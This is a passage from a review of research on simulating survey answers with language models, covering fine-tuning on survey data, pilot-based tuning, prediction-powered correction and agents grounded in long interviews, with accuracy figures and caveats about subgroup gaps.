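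Most of the improvement depends little on which country the prompt names. Even with the wrong country, the trained model averages 0.786, more than four-fifths of the way from 0.613 to 0.823. It has mainly learned how people in general answer such questions and how much they disagree. Some of the gain also comes from correcting a weakness of the instruction-tuned version. Llama-3-8B-Base, which has no instruction tuning, scored 0.765 before training and 0.812 after.

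The models' answers varied less from country to country than people's did, both before and after training. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3, the variation shrank after training.

The trained models also did better on a survey they were not trained on, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. In the medium-GDP countries, Llama-3's 1 − JSD rose from 0.613 to 0.755. Its most likely option matched the country's most common answer on 57% of questions, up from 45%.

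Cao and colleagues don't establish that their trained model beats a simple average of other countries' answers. They report that the average of the training countries' real answers scores only 0.51 in African countries on familiar questions, while the trained model scores 0.83 there when given a random country's name. An average over countries should do at least as well as one country picked at random, so this comparison needs checking.

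In later work, Lin and colleagues also report that training three small models on survey material raised accuracy in AlignSurvey by about 10 to 15 percentage points and roughly halved the Wasserstein distance.

The largest effort is the simulator in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, whose author founded the company that sells it. It was trained on more than 12 million published answer distributions, each for one group and one question, from about 40 countries. The simulator receives the national result and predicts how a group differs from it, so a prediction of no difference is as accurate as the national result itself. On opinion surveys of the kind it had trained on, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the clear group differences, compared with 77% for a statistical model. Without any such training, Claude Opus 5 reached 83% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached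 81%. On new questions, both Claude models were more accurate than the simulator. Their average total variation distances were 0.037 for Opus 5 and 0.033 for Opus 5.5, compared with 0.047 for the simulator.

For questions that surveys repeat, an even simpler method was more accurate than the simulator. It assumes that each group's difference from the national figure has not changed since it was last measured. In a test on recent surveys, this method had an error of 0.041, compared with 0.046 for the simulator.

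Training on too few answers can make a model less realistic. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models on answers from three surveys, including the WVS. It measured variety with a ratio that is 1 when a model's answers are as varied as people's and higher when the model's are less varied. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started close to 1, but early in training it rose to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey.

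### Tuning on a small pilot survey

Many survey teams first try their questionnaire on a few dozen people. In June 2026, Choi and colleagues tested whether the answers from such a pilot are enough to tune a simulator. They trained Qwen3-8B on the answers of 74 respondents to the South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation, then had it predict the answers of the other 1,392.

One trained version of the model writes its answer as text. The other has an added classifier, a small network that turns the model's internal state directly into a probability for each answer option. The table compares both versions with two kinds of prompt. All the measures concern each person's ability to tell true statements from false ones. The last column shows how well the simulated data reproduce the real relationships between this ability and 12 traits, such as age and skepticism.

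| Method | EMD (lower is better) | Correlation with individuals | Concordance of relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, one statement at a time | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents' answers | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Training, written answer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Training, added classifier | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

The version with the classifier scores best on all three measures, but its advantage over the one-statement prompt is clear only for the EMD. The version that writes its answers does worse than that prompt on all three, although it was trained on data from the same 74 people. The researchers trained each version only once, so another run or another pilot sample could change the ranking.

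Despite the good overall result, the concordance was only 0.40 among conservatives, compared with 0.73 among liberals and 0.86 among independents. It was also lower among people aged 55–69 (0.69). The figure for conservatives is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.65). If the pilot had the same political mix as the other respondents, it contained only about 11 conservatives, which may be too few for the model to learn from. Choi and colleagues checked subgroups only for this version of the model, so they can't say whether training widened the gap or left it unchanged.

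A pilot can also correct a model's answers without any training, through a method called prediction-powered inference. For each question, it starts from the pilot's average and adjusts it:

estimate = pilot average + λ × (model's average for the other respondents − model's average for the pilot respondents)

The weight λ is larger when the model's answers follow people's answers more closely in the pilot. The correction moved the least accurate prompt's estimate of the average rating of false statements from 1.77 to 2.12, closer to the real figure of 2.04. The other three prompts' estimates had been within 0.03 of the real figure, and the correction moved them further from it, to 2.11 or 2.12. The corrected estimates were probably close to the pilot's own average, in which case the language model added very little.

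*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025), by Huang, Li and Shao, describes a method that trains the model on how answers shift from one group to another, and then optionally on a few real answers to the new question. According to Choi and colleagues, the method reduces the real data needed by 53 to 69%.

### Agents built from long interviews

The most detailed profiles come from a study of 1,052 Americans by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The researchers then put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as that person.

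The test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey and left out 27 that nearly repeated an interview question. With five traits in the prompt, the model matched 60.4% of participants' answers. The interview raised this to 69.4%, and participants' answers to other survey questions worked about equally well (69.3%). Interview and survey answers together reached 72.8%, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 75.2% after training on other participants' interviews and answers. When participants answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

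The model finds some answers in the transcript and infers others. The interviews directly answer about one question in ten and contain clues to the answer for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The facts in the transcript matter more than its style, since replacing it with a list of its main points lowered accuracy only to 68.7%. With 80% of the transcript removed at random, accuracy was still 67.1%, so a much shorter interview might provide most of the benefit.

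The 2024 version of the study, which used GPT-4o, reported that interviews reduced the accuracy gaps between racial and ideological groups. The newer results support this only in part. The table shows the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups in percentage points. The last column gives the same gap for how consistently people repeated their own answers.

| Groups compared | Five traits | Interview | Survey answers | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
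|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Survey answers significantly narrowed the ideological gap, with or without the interview, but the interview alone did not. The racial gap doubled with the interview, but accuracy must still have risen by at least 3.5 points for every racial group, because overall accuracy rose by 9 points and the gap never exceeded 3.6. The remaining gaps by race and ideology are no larger than the differences in how consistently people in those groups answer.

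Richer profiles also made the simulated population more realistic. The spread of the model's answers was 70% of the human spread with five traits and 87% with interviews and survey answers. The average correlation between simulated attitudes and political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, closer to the 0.26 among real people. The attitudes of simulated conservatives and liberals were therefore still too predictable, but much less so.

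All of this evidence comes from US adults interviewed in English. People without a high school degree made up only 2.3% of the sample, against a target of 10.6%, so the results are least certain for a group whose answers models may already simulate poorly. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Neither the ISSP nor the WVS has interviews like these, and nobody has shown that such interviews would raise accuracy as much for Iraqis or Ethiopians as they did for Americans.
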